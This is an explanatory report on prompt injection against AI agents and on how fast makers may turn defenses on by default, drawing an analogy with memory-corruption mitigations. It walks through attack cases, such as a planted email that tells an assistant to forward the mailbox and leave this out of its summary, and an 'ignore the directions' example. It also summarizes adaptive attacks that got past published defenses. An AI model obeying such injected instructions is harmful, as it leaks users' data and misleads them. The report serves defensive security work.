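# How quickly prompt injection defenses will become default in deployed AI agents

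## Prompt injection, memory corruption and the forecasting argument

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around an AI language model. An attacker writes text that the model will read, and the text overrides the instructions the model should follow. The attack is most dangerous against agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line, because a hijacked agent can send messages, delete files or spend money. Defenses exist, though none stops every attack. Few users are likely to install or configure one, so their protection depends mostly on which defenses the agent's maker turns on by default.

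Agents have been in wide use for only a few years, so it is hard to judge directly how soon makers will turn on prompt injection defenses by default. The history of protections against memory corruption may help. Memory corruption is a kind of program error that lets attackers change data in a computer's memory and often take over the program. Attackers have exploited it for decades, and engineers responded with a series of protections. Some reached nearly every computer, while others stayed optional for many years. If similar factors drive adoption in both cases, the time the older protections took to become default gives a rough estimate for the newer ones.

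### An agent and an injected email

Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is an ordinary program that accepts a fixed set of inputs, such as one that searches the web, writes a file or sends an email. The model only produces text, and a surrounding program, called the runtime, turns some of that text into actions.

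The runtime creates a list of messages containing the system prompt, which holds standing instructions and tool descriptions, followed by the user's request. It passes this list to the model. When the model outputs a tool request, the runtime runs the tool, appends the result to the list and passes the longer list back to the model. The loop ends when the model's output indicates that the task is complete, or after a maximum number of steps.

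Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's email. The model outputs a call to the mail-reading tool, and the runtime adds a dozen messages to the list. One message, from a stranger, has some ordinary text about an invoice, followed by a sentence asking any AI assistant to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address and leave this out of the summary. The model's input is now a single run of text in which the user's request and the stranger's sentence are both plain English instructions. If the model follows the stranger's instruction, it outputs a call to the mail-sending tool. The runtime executes the call, which is well formed and uses a permission the user granted. The user then receives a normal-looking summary.

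The attacker in this example only had to send an email, and never had access to the user's computer or password. The system prompt may well have included a warning about such tricks, but as Pirch and colleagues point out, such a warning works only if the model follows it, and later text can override it.

This form of the attack is called indirect because the attacker puts the instruction in content the agent reads instead of typing it to the agent. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, were the first to describe it. They built a test application that could read email, look up contacts and send messages, all with mock data. A planted email made the application forward the same malicious text to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then read it, so the injection could spread like a computer worm. They also tried attacks on a real product, Microsoft's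 Bing Chat. When a user opened the chat sidebar next to a web page, text on the page that was invisible to the user could still steer the model.

Criminals have since taken up the idea. In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described phishing emails that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The recipient saw a password-protected attachment, while hidden instructions in the same message could make an assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent when it summarized the inbox. In another example, hidden text in an invoice email told the summarizing model to add a fake priority action changing a vendor's payment details. Barracuda's account is good evidence that attackers are trying this, but weak evidence of how often it works, because the company did not say how widespread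 the phishing campaign was.

The term "prompt injection" is older than the indirect form of the attack. Willison (2022) proposed it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside published some examples. Goodside had asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence was an order to ignore the directions and output "Haha pwned!!", and the model did so, even when Goodside warned it in the prompt that the text might contain such a trick.

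*Prompt Injection, 2022 vs Today* (Sandoval, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which about 31 percent of attacks succeeded against undefended GPT-3 models, and the most capable version was easier to fool than the smaller ones. Sandoval argues that this is because injections exploit the same readiness to follow instructions that makes a model useful. In 2022 a successful injection usually produced only embarrassing text, but it can make a model with tools act on the attacker's instructions.

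### A stack overflow

Memory corruption mostly affects programs written in C and C++, which leave the programmer to check that data fits in the space set aside for it. The classic case is the stack overflow, which *StackGuard*, by Cowan, Pu and colleagues, explains in detail.

A program consists largely of functions, pieces of code that call one another. When one function calls another, the computer stores a return address, the place in the code where it should resume once the called function has finished. It keeps this address on the stack, an area of memory that also holds the functions' temporary data. If a function reserves 64 bytes for a visitor's name but doesn't check the name's length, an attacker can send 200 bytes. The first 64 fill the reserved space, and the rest overwrite whatever lies beyond it, including the return address.

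Some of the attacker's 200 bytes are machine instructions, and the bytes that overwrite the return address give the location of those instructions. When the function finishes, the processor jumps to that location and runs the instructions with all the privileges of the original program. In the attacks that Cowan and colleagues studied, the target was typically a program with administrator rights, and the injected code opened a command line, which gave the attacker control of the machine. The attacker did not need to know the exact locations in memory, because they could write the new address several times and put instructions that do nothing before the code, so that a jump into this padding would still reach the code.

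### Data treated as instruction

In both prompt injection and memory corruption, somebody supplies input that the system should only store, display or summarize, and the system acts on it as an instruction. The underlying reason is also similar. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, explains that nothing in a computer's memory determines how the processor will interpret the bits stored there. text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks* (2025) traces the problem to the von Neumann architecture, a basic design choice that keeps code and data in the same memory. The alternative, the Harvard architecture, keeps them apart and would have prevented this whole class of attack.

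A large language model (LLM) also receives data and commands in the same input. In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) compare prompt injection with memory corruption and write that "LLM inputs are also LLM commands". Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents in 2026 and found that all four still placed trusted and untrusted text in one shared context.

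Willison first compared prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a field meant for, say, a username. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never reads the data as a command. Four days after naming prompt injection, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it. He hoped for a similar separation in language models, but said in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture. For now, agent developers are in roughly the position that C programmers have long been in with memory corruption. They cannot easily remove the flaw, so they have to make it harder to exploit.

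### Mitigations

A mitigation makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. Programmers could in principle avoid memory corruption by fixing every bug or by rewriting their software in a safer language. In their survey *Eternal War in Memory*, Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2014) dismissed wholesale rewriting as unrealistic because billions of lines of C and C++ are in use. Mitigations leave the code as it is. When an attack triggers one, the program usually stops, which inconveniences its users but is much better than losing control of the machine.

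Five of them recur in the historical record, and each obstructs the attack described above at a different point. A stack canary is a secret value stored next to the return address. An overflow that reaches the address will normally overwrite the canary first, so the program checks the canary before the function returns. Non-executable memory, which Windows calls Data Execution Prevention (DEP), stops the processor from running anything stored in areas meant for data. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) loads code and data at unpredictable addresses, so the attacker does not know which location to write over the return address. Control-flow integrity checks that the program jumps only to places its developers intended. Memory tagging attaches a small label to each piece of memory and to each pointer (a stored address the program uses to reach that memory), and the hardware blocks any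 access where the labels differ.

All of these have gaps. Cowan and colleagues listed two ways around the canary in the paper that presented it. According to *xTag* (2022), a proposal for tagging on Intel processors, the earlier mitigations pushed attackers toward more advanced techniques, such as reusing code already in the program, and researchers then turned to the root causes of corruption. Imperfect protection can still be worth having. *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety* (Erlingsson, 2025) partly attributes a marked fall in complete takeovers of Apple's client software to the company's combined use of several mitigations since 2019. It also notes that the market price of such attacks rose sharply over the same period. A forecast about agents should therefore not assume that a defense must be complete before a maker will ship it.

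### The forecasting argument

A defense is on by default if it is active in a new installation unless somebody turns it off. It is opt-in if it stays inactive until a user or developer turns it on. The adoption lag is the number of years between when a defense's design is first made public and when the defense becomes default in a named product or group of products.

With these terms the reasoning is simple. A defense first published in year *d* becomes default in year *d* + *L*, where *L* is its lag. Nobody knows *L* in advance for a new defense, but past mitigations supply a spread of values. As a first approximation, the chance that the new defense will be default by year *t* is the share of past lags that were no longer than *t* − *d*. If four out of ten past mitigations had taken seven years or less, say, a defense published in 2023 would have a 40 percent chance of being default by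 2030. A forecaster would then raise or lower that figure for anything known to speed or slow adoption. The argument needs four premises:

1. An observer can measure whether a defense is on by default in a given product at a given date.
2. The historical record gives the adoption lags of past mitigations.
3. A forecaster can identify the factors that made those lags longer or shorter.
4. Those factors act on agents in a comparable way.

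It is easy to mistake the date a defense became available for the date it became default. Erlingsson describes four kinds of protection against memory corruption, all of them in large-scale production use somewhere, and adds that their use remains "the exception, not the rule". These protections were available long before ordinary software came with them switched on. Agents show the same gap. Pirch and colleagues found that securely running the agents they tested required detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration.

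Some of the historical lags had not ended when people measured them. In 2014, Szekeres and colleagues reported that no widely used technique enforced control-flow integrity, nine years after its publication. By 2025, Windows 10, Android and the Chrome browser enforced some form of it, according to Erlingsson. A forecaster in 2014 who left out control-flow integrity because its lag had no end date would have concluded that mitigations spread faster than they do. Statisticians call a lag censored when only its minimum length is known, and the estimate has to use that minimum.

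The 2014 survey compares eight techniques on factors that may affect their adoption. The three in wide use (canaries, non-executable memory and ASLR) each slowed programs by less than 10 percent and caused few compatibility problems. Each of the other five either at least doubled a program's running time or had trouble working with shared libraries, the ready-made code on which most programs rely. A comparison of eight techniques at one moment cannot separate the effect of speed on adoption from that of compatibility, and this one leaves out public incidents and legal liability.

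If the factors cannot be identified, a forecaster can still use the raw spread of past lags and accept a wider range of dates. The forecaster has no such fallback if the factors do not act on agents in a comparable way. The history of compilers and processors cannot establish that they do, and the claim faces serious objections. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), for example, contrasts deterministic hardware protections with the probabilistic behavior of a model. There is at least some initial reason to take the claim seriously, because agent makers have to decide whether a defense is worth the delay it adds and the legitimate tasks it breaks, and the makers of operating systems and compilers faced much the same decision.

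## The defenses available to agents and how well they work

A developer can try to stop the malicious email from the previous section before the model reads it, inside the model, when the model requests the mail-sending tool, or when data is about to leave the machine. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* distinguishes probabilistic defenses, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever text the model produces. Microsoft uses both, and compares its measures for limiting the damage of a successful injection to older defenses such as stack canaries, ASLR and DEP.

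Researchers mostly judge a defense by its attack success rate, which is the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's goal, and its utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. The two numbers need to be read together, because an agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would complete no tasks.

### Marking untrusted text

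The simplest defenses change only the text the model receives. Microsoft researchers published the best-known one, spotlighting, in March 2024. The runtime transforms any outside content before adding it to the messages, and the system prompt explains the transformation and instructs the model to ignore instructions inside the transformed text. The transformation can take three forms. Delimiting puts a randomly chosen marker before and after the content. Datamarking inserts a special character throughout it, for example between words. Encoding rewrites it in a scheme such as base64, which the model can decode but which looks nothing like an ordinary request.

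Datamarking might replace every space in a stranger's email with a caret. If the email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox, the model can still read it, and only the model's compliance with the system prompt keeps it from acting on it. Prompt sandwiching, from October 2024, relies on the model in the same way. It repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, so that the last instruction is legitimate.

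### Training the model to rank instructions

A developer can also train the model to prioritize some instructions over others. In April 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed a way to do this called the instruction hierarchy. They trained a model on conversations with conflicting instructions, so that it would follow the system prompt over the user, and the user over anything in a web page or tool result.

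StruQ, published in February 2024, puts the request and the data in separate fields divided by reserved markers. The software strips those markers from the data so that an attacker cannot forge them. The model's training examples include injections in the data field, paired with answers that ignore them. SecAlign, published in October 2024, trains the model to prefer an answer that obeys the user over one that obeys an injection in the same input. Meta SecAlign (July 2025) is an openly available model trained this way.

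If the training works, the model treats the stranger's sentence as part of the email's content and may mention the odd request in its summary. But if some new wording gets past the training, nothing else stops the model from using the mail-sending tool. Early versions failed often. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite tests in which the instruction hierarchy on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, let through 68 percent of known attacks on one benchmark and 75 percent on another.

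### Detectors

A detector is a separate model that classifies text as safe or malicious before the agent acts on it. Protect AI, a security company, published one in 2024. Others include PromptGuard, PIGuard, Google's Model Armor and Microsoft's Prompt Shields. Most are small language models fine-tuned on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. When the detector flags the stranger's email, the runtime can withhold it from the agent or alert the user.

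A direct instruction to forward the whole mailbox resembles the attacks in the training data, so a detector would probably catch it. But an attacker can phrase the same request as routine office procedure, and a detector that flagged every such sentence would also block a lot of real email. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, objects to the whole approach, arguing that catching 99 percent of attacks is "a failing grade" in application security because attackers look for the remaining 1 percent.

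Two newer detectors look for changes in a model's behavior instead of suspicious wording. DataSentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the email. If the model doesn't return the key, it has probably followed instructions in the email. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a neutral request to summarize the tool results. If the agent tries to forward the mailbox in both runs, the instruction must have come from the email, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

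### Adaptive attacks on these defenses

Most of the papers that introduced these defenses reported attack success rates near zero, but the tests usually used a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker can study the defense first and design an attack to get past it, which is called an adaptive attack. In 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defenses against adaptive attacks and got past all of them, with success rates above 50 percent (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*).

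In October 2025, a larger study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 published defenses. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In each of their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes candidate injections, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the best to produce the next batch. In one version a language model rewrites the candidates, and in another the attacking model also learns from its scores through reinforcement learning. The team also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to write successful injections by hand.

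Two of the 12 defenses protect against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. The other ten concern prompt injection:

| Defense | Approach | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% success |
| StruQ | Training | Success in every case tested |
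| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% success |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% success against each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% success |
| Data Sentinel | Checks for a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76% success, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Known attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2 percent of the time against Meta SecAlign. Human contestants did even better than automated search. On a subset of scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared the two, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, and the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

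These percentages do not estimate how often an ordinary attack would work. The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and gave the attacking program feedback such as the detector's confidence score. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Somebody who emails a stranger's assistant usually sees none of this. The team also followed each defense's original test procedure, so the rates are not comparable across defenses. The study does establish that a determined attacker can get past every one of these defenses. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful, because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks.

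None of the 12 was a system-level defense, in which ordinary software around the model enforces a rule regardless of what the model decides. The study's results therefore do not directly apply to the designs described later in this section.

### Figures from system cards

Training has improved since then. Nasr and colleagues attributed the failure of StruQ and Meta SecAlign to training against a fixed set of attacks. Drawing on earlier research on image classifiers, they argued that training makes a model robust only if it keeps generating new attacks. OpenAI now does something close to this with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that produces injections during training so that the model learns to resist them.

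OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections in the company's GPT-Red tests, up from 96.23 percent. The share of attacks that succeeded fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77 percent to 0.21 percent. The 96.23 percent figure matches the one for GPT-5.6 Sol in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which also warned that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

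GPT-Red supplied both the training and test attacks, so part of the gain may be specific to that attacker. An outside test by Gray Swan, a company that runs prompt injection contests, showed a smaller improvement. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests to estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario. The chance was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from a fixed collection, so an attacker who tuned them to Astra might succeed more often.

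The number of attempts matters a great deal because an attacker can easily send another email. In a Gray Swan test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, attackers succeeded in 4.7 percent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99 percent of the time. The lower observed figure suggests that the risk varies by scenario, with some attacks succeeding after a few attempts and others failing even after many.

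How well defenses work also depends on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 recorded no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with additional safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its newer Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. A developer could reasonably consider these rates a large improvement and ship the models, but none of the results guarantees that an attack will fail.

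### User confirmation

The remaining defenses are meant to prevent harm even when an injection takes control of the model. The most familiar is asking the user for approval before a risky action. This defense has no publication date because programs asked for approval long before agents existed.

In the email example, when the agent requested the mail-sending tool, the runtime would show a message such as "Forward 4,000 messages to this address?" A user who had only asked for a summary would probably refuse. The attacker's email would be harder to spot among a dozen that the user had asked the agent to send. People also stop reading these messages when they see too many. Willison points out that this can happen even to experts, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while tired from jet lag.

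How well confirmation works depends partly on whether software or the model decides when to ask. In Microsoft's Outlook, Copilot can draft a message, but the user has to send it, so an injection cannot skip that step. OpenAI trains Astra to follow a written confirmation policy, which leaves the decision to the model. In tests of OpenAI's models on realistic office tasks, the policy lowered the share of runs with an unintended harmful outcome from 18.8 to 8.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, which started with a lower rate, the share fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent. The tasks used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so they measure carelessness more than resistance to an attacker, who could try to persuade the model that no confirmation is needed.

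### Sandboxes and limits on permissions and outgoing data

A sandbox limits what the agent's process can do to the rest of the computer, such as which files it can open. This helps when an injection makes the agent run harmful code, but it doesn't help with the stranger's email. Tallam and Miller (2025) note in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that an agent with permission to send mail can leak data through an ordinary-looking message without breaking any of the sandbox's rules.

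Taking away the permission an attack needs works much better. If the agent that summarizes the mailbox can read mail but not send it, the forwarding attack fails every time because the runtime has no mail-sending tool to run. This kind of theft requires three things, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them prevents it. The principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs dates from at least 1975, and in June 2025, 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere turned it into a set of designs for agents. Agents built this way can no longer solve "arbitrary tasks", in the researchers' words as quoted by Willison (2025) in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

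Developers also have to consider less obvious ways for data to leak. A chat window that displays images from the web requests them from whatever address the model writes, and that address can contain stolen text. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported this problem, Microsoft blocked that route outright and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. These fixes are deterministic, but they cover only the routes somebody has thought of. Even a harmless tool can leak one bit of information to an attacker who can see whether the agent calls it.

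### The dual LLM pattern and CaMeL

Permission limits are awkward for an assistant that needs to both read and send mail. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 25 April 2023) proposes splitting the work between two models so that the assistant can keep both abilities. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output only by a name, such as "summary 1", which the surrounding software replaces with the text when it displays the result.

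The stranger's email can no longer trigger the mail-sending tool, because the model that reads the email can't call that tool. But an injection can still cause harm when the plan needs a detail from the untrusted content. Suppose the user asks the agent to send a document to an address given in an email. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an injection can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker.

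Debenedetti and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published CaMeL in March 2025 to close this gap. CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a set of security policies and an interpreter, which is a program that runs code step by step.

The privileged model starts by writing a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. For a request to send the March statement to the billing address in the latest invoice email, the program might be:

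```
message = find_email("latest invoice")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the billing address", message, format=EmailAddress)
statement = get_file("March statement")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=statement)
```

The privileged model writes all of this before anything opens the email, so text in the email cannot add a step that forwards the mailbox. The quarantined model then reads the message, and its answer must have the required format, here an email address. An injection can still determine which address the quarantined model returns.

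To handle that possibility, the interpreter tags every value with its source and who may read it. These tags are called capabilities, and a value derived from another inherits them. The message came from an outside sender, so the address also has an untrusted source, even if it looks ordinary. The statement might have a tag that allows only the user and the user's colleagues to read it.

Before every tool call, the interpreter checks that tool's policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend the system, describes these policies as Python functions that inspect the call and the tags on its arguments, then return "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy might always allow reading mail but allow sending only if the recipient is known and trusted. The address in the example fails this test, so the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user to approve it.

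CaMeL can allow safe calls because its plan exists before the untrusted text arrives, and only particular values depend on that text. In an ordinary agent, all text goes into one list, so every later output of the model depends on the untrusted email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models CaMeL mathematically, shows that a mail tool that checked for untrusted influence would refuse every call from such an agent.

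### How strong CaMeL's guarantee is

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks under attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in the data of simulated workplaces, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. They also report that no injection of the kinds CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. They caution that the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, as did the tests that had made the defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* look strong.

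That caution applies less to the central guarantee, which is supported by proofs as well as a benchmark. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains these proofs, which are computer-checked and cover small example programs. In the plain dual LLM pattern, an injection cannot add a tool call but can still alter a value that the plan uses. In an example where tags mark the user's notes as private and the policy refuses to send private data, the notes stay secret whatever the quarantined model outputs, so an adaptive attacker gains nothing by finding better wording. However, the paper also found that refusals can reveal the notes if the attacker can see the refused requests and their arguments.

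An attacker would do better to go after the conditions under which the guarantee holds:

- **The summary.** CaMeL controls actions and does not check text meant for a human reader. In the original example, the program would fetch the morning's mail, summarize it and display the result. The mailbox would stay private, but an injection could still distort the summary. The fake payment instruction that Barracuda described could still work.
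- **Side channels.** CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks against their own system. In one sort of leak, a program crashes only if a secret has a certain value, and an outsider can see whether it crashed. Tallam and Miller give the example of a loop that makes as many harmless web requests as the value of a secret number.
- **Labels and policies.** Somebody has to write a policy for each tool and decide which sources are trusted. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so a user who pastes an attacker's text into it defeats the protection.
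- **Several agents.** One agent may delegate work by writing an instruction to another. If the instruction contains text from an email, the second agent receives the attacker's words as a trusted request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) proposes an interpreter that forbids this and passes the data separately, with its tags.

Many tasks, such as "do what the instructions in this file say", also require untrusted text to determine the agent's next action. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that many defenses look good on existing benchmarks because those benchmarks contain few such tasks. None of the eight defenses it tested combined trustworthiness, high utility and low delay.

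### FIDES and Progent

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers published in May 2025, also tracks information but does not require a complete program in advance. It labels data by whether the source is trustworthy and by who may see it, and ordinary software checks these labels before consequential tool calls. If the stranger's email influences a request to send mail, the request carries an untrusted label and the check can block it. Narisetty and colleagues point out that, in practice, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

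Progent (April 2025) is simpler and closer to permission limits. For each task, a language model uses the user's request to write rules for which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary software then checks every call against those rules. If the user asked for a summary of their email, the rules would let the agent read email but not send it, so the software would block any attempt to forward the mailbox. A developer can add Progent to an existing agent without changing its internals, whereas CaMeL requires rebuilding the agent.

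This approach leaves Progent with two weaknesses. It checks a call's arguments but not where they came from, so rules that allow sending to any address also allow sending to an attacker's. It can also use a model to revise its rules as the agent works, and because that model reads tool results, an injection in them might cause it to permit the attacker's action.

Progent's designers reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. They also attacked the model that writes its rules and reported success rates of roughly 0.5 to 4.2 percent. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues ran a similar test with a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that served as the agent and also wrote Progent's rules. They combined eight user tasks from each of three simulated workplaces with all the planted attacks and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack was a single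 handwritten template that presented the malicious action as a routine step with prior approval.

| Workplace | Attack success, undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, Progent (standard attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
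| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The banking result is the most encouraging, since successful attacks fell by nine-tenths while the agent completed as many tasks as before. The Slack result is harder to interpret because the agent also completed less than half as many legitimate tasks, and an agent that gets less done will also carry out fewer of an attacker's instructions. In the office workspace, no attack worked even without a defense, so Progent halved the completed tasks for no measured gain in security. Under the adaptive attack, mean utility fell slightly further, to 25.8 percent, and the defended runs needed about 15 times as many model calls.

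Oddly, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that making the injection sound harmless to the rule-writing model also made it less forceful as a command to the agent. In that case, the low success rate partly reflects a weak attack. They did not try automated optimization or an attack that uses only permitted actions, so their experiment is much less demanding than the tests in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They also work for a company that builds agent security tools on the same principle as the defense they tested. The experiment therefore gives only modest support to the view that system-level defenses hold up better.

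### Dating the designs

For system-level defenses, deciding when the adoption lag starts takes some judgment. CaMeL appeared in March 2025, but its use of two models comes from Willison's proposal of April 2023, and its tagging comes from computer security research of the 1970s and 1980s. It makes more sense to measure the lag from the first design that an agent maker could have applied to prompt injection than from the oldest of these ideas, because there were no agents to protect at that time.

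By that rule, as of December 2026, StruQ and spotlighting are a little under three years old, and CaMeL, Progent and FIDES are between one and a half and two. The dual LLM pattern is more than three and a half. Counting CaMeL as a revision of that pattern would move its starting date back almost two years, doubling its age.

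## What "on by default" means and which agents meet it

A forecast needs a rule for deciding when a defense has become default. The earlier definition, active in a new installation unless somebody turns it off, is enough for a defense with a simple switch. It is less useful for a defense that covers only part of a product, has no switch, or relies on a user who approves everything. Microsoft faced the problem of partial coverage when it added DEP, its form of non-executable memory, to Windows.

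### The adoption ladder

For any given product, a defense stands on one of five steps:

1. Published: the design is public, but nobody offers a version that a developer could use.
2. Available: a developer can obtain the defense and add it, but the product does not include it.
3. Opt-in: the product includes the defense, which stays inactive until somebody turns it on.
4. Opt-out: the defense is active in a new installation, and somebody can turn it off.
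5. Always on: the defense is active, and neither users nor administrators can turn it off.

A defense is on by default if it is opt-out or always on. The same defense can have a different status in different products. For example, the sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, is opt-in there, but it is also available to makers of other agents because Anthropic releases the underlying software as an open-source package. Copilot cannot send the emails it drafts in Outlook, which is an always-on defense.

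Microsoft's *Understanding DEP as a mitigation technology part 1* (2009) describes four modes in which Windows could apply DEP:

| Mode | Programs it protects | Where it was the default |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-In | Only those that opt in | Client systems such as Windows XP and Vista |
| Opt-Out | All except those that opt out | Server systems such as Windows Server 2003 and 2008 |
| Always On | All, whether or not they are compatible | 64-bit programs on 64-bit Windows |
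| Always Off | None | Neither client nor server systems |

Windows XP with Service Pack 2 turned DEP on by default for only some programs, and only on suitable processors. Microsoft's *How to determine that hardware DEP is available and configured* explains that the default setting applied DEP only to Windows system components and services. Microsoft had opted in many of the programs that came with Windows, 305 by its engineers' count. A web browser or document viewer from another company ran without DEP unless somebody opted it in. On 64-bit Windows, 64-bit programs always had DEP, while 32-bit programs followed the system-wide setting.

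### Products, use and coverage

As with DEP, the adoption date for an agent defense depends on what one counts. The share of products is the fraction of agents that ship with the defense on by default, and the share of use is the fraction of sessions that run with it on. Coverage is how much of what an agent can do the defense applies to.

The share of agents that ship with a defense on by default can differ widely from the share of sessions that run with it on and the share of actions it covers. Suppose three of ten agents ship with a sandbox on by default, and those three account for 80 percent of all sessions. Users turn the sandbox off in a quarter of those sessions, and where it stays on, it covers 40 percent of the agent's actions. Then 30 percent of agents have the sandbox on by default and 60 percent of sessions run with it on (0.8 × 0.75), but only 24 percent of all actions take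 place inside it (0.6 × 0.4), assuming every session has about the same number of actions.

The share of products is the easiest to measure, since anyone can install an agent and check its settings. But it gives an obscure agent the same weight as Muse, Meta's personal agent. Muse passed 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, according to figures from the analytics company Sensor Tower reported in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026).

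Downloads are a poor guide to the share of use because they don't show which settings people run. Even companies may not know which settings their employees run. Columbus found that corporate security teams had no central view of what Muse could access.

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default for approval before it edited files or ran most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions nevertheless started in a mode that bypasses those checks. About 62 percent of users had either tried that mode or told the program to stop asking for approval of a shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system). Claude Code met the definition of "on by default", but a substantial part of its use lacked this protection.

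Finding out what a defense covers requires reading its documentation. When a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, it contains shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it, as do the servers that connect the agent to other services. The label "has a sandbox" would hide these limits, just as "has DEP" didn't show whether Windows XP protected other companies' programs.

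The share of products is the most practical of these measures for a forecast, provided the question also states how much of each product the defense must cover. The share of use would be more relevant to safety, but outsiders could rarely resolve a forecast based on it.

### Where the definition is hard to apply

When a model has been trained to resist injections, there is no setting to check. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta trained Muse's model to follow instructions over long tasks with "inherent awareness of prompt injection". Users can't turn that awareness off, so the defense seems to be always on from the day the model ships. However, many agents let users choose a different model, perhaps an older one with less training, so the relevant model is the one a new user gets without choosing. "Trained to resist injections" could also describe anything from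 a handful of examples to months of automated attacks, so counting training as a default defense requires a test result, whereas other defenses can be checked by their settings.

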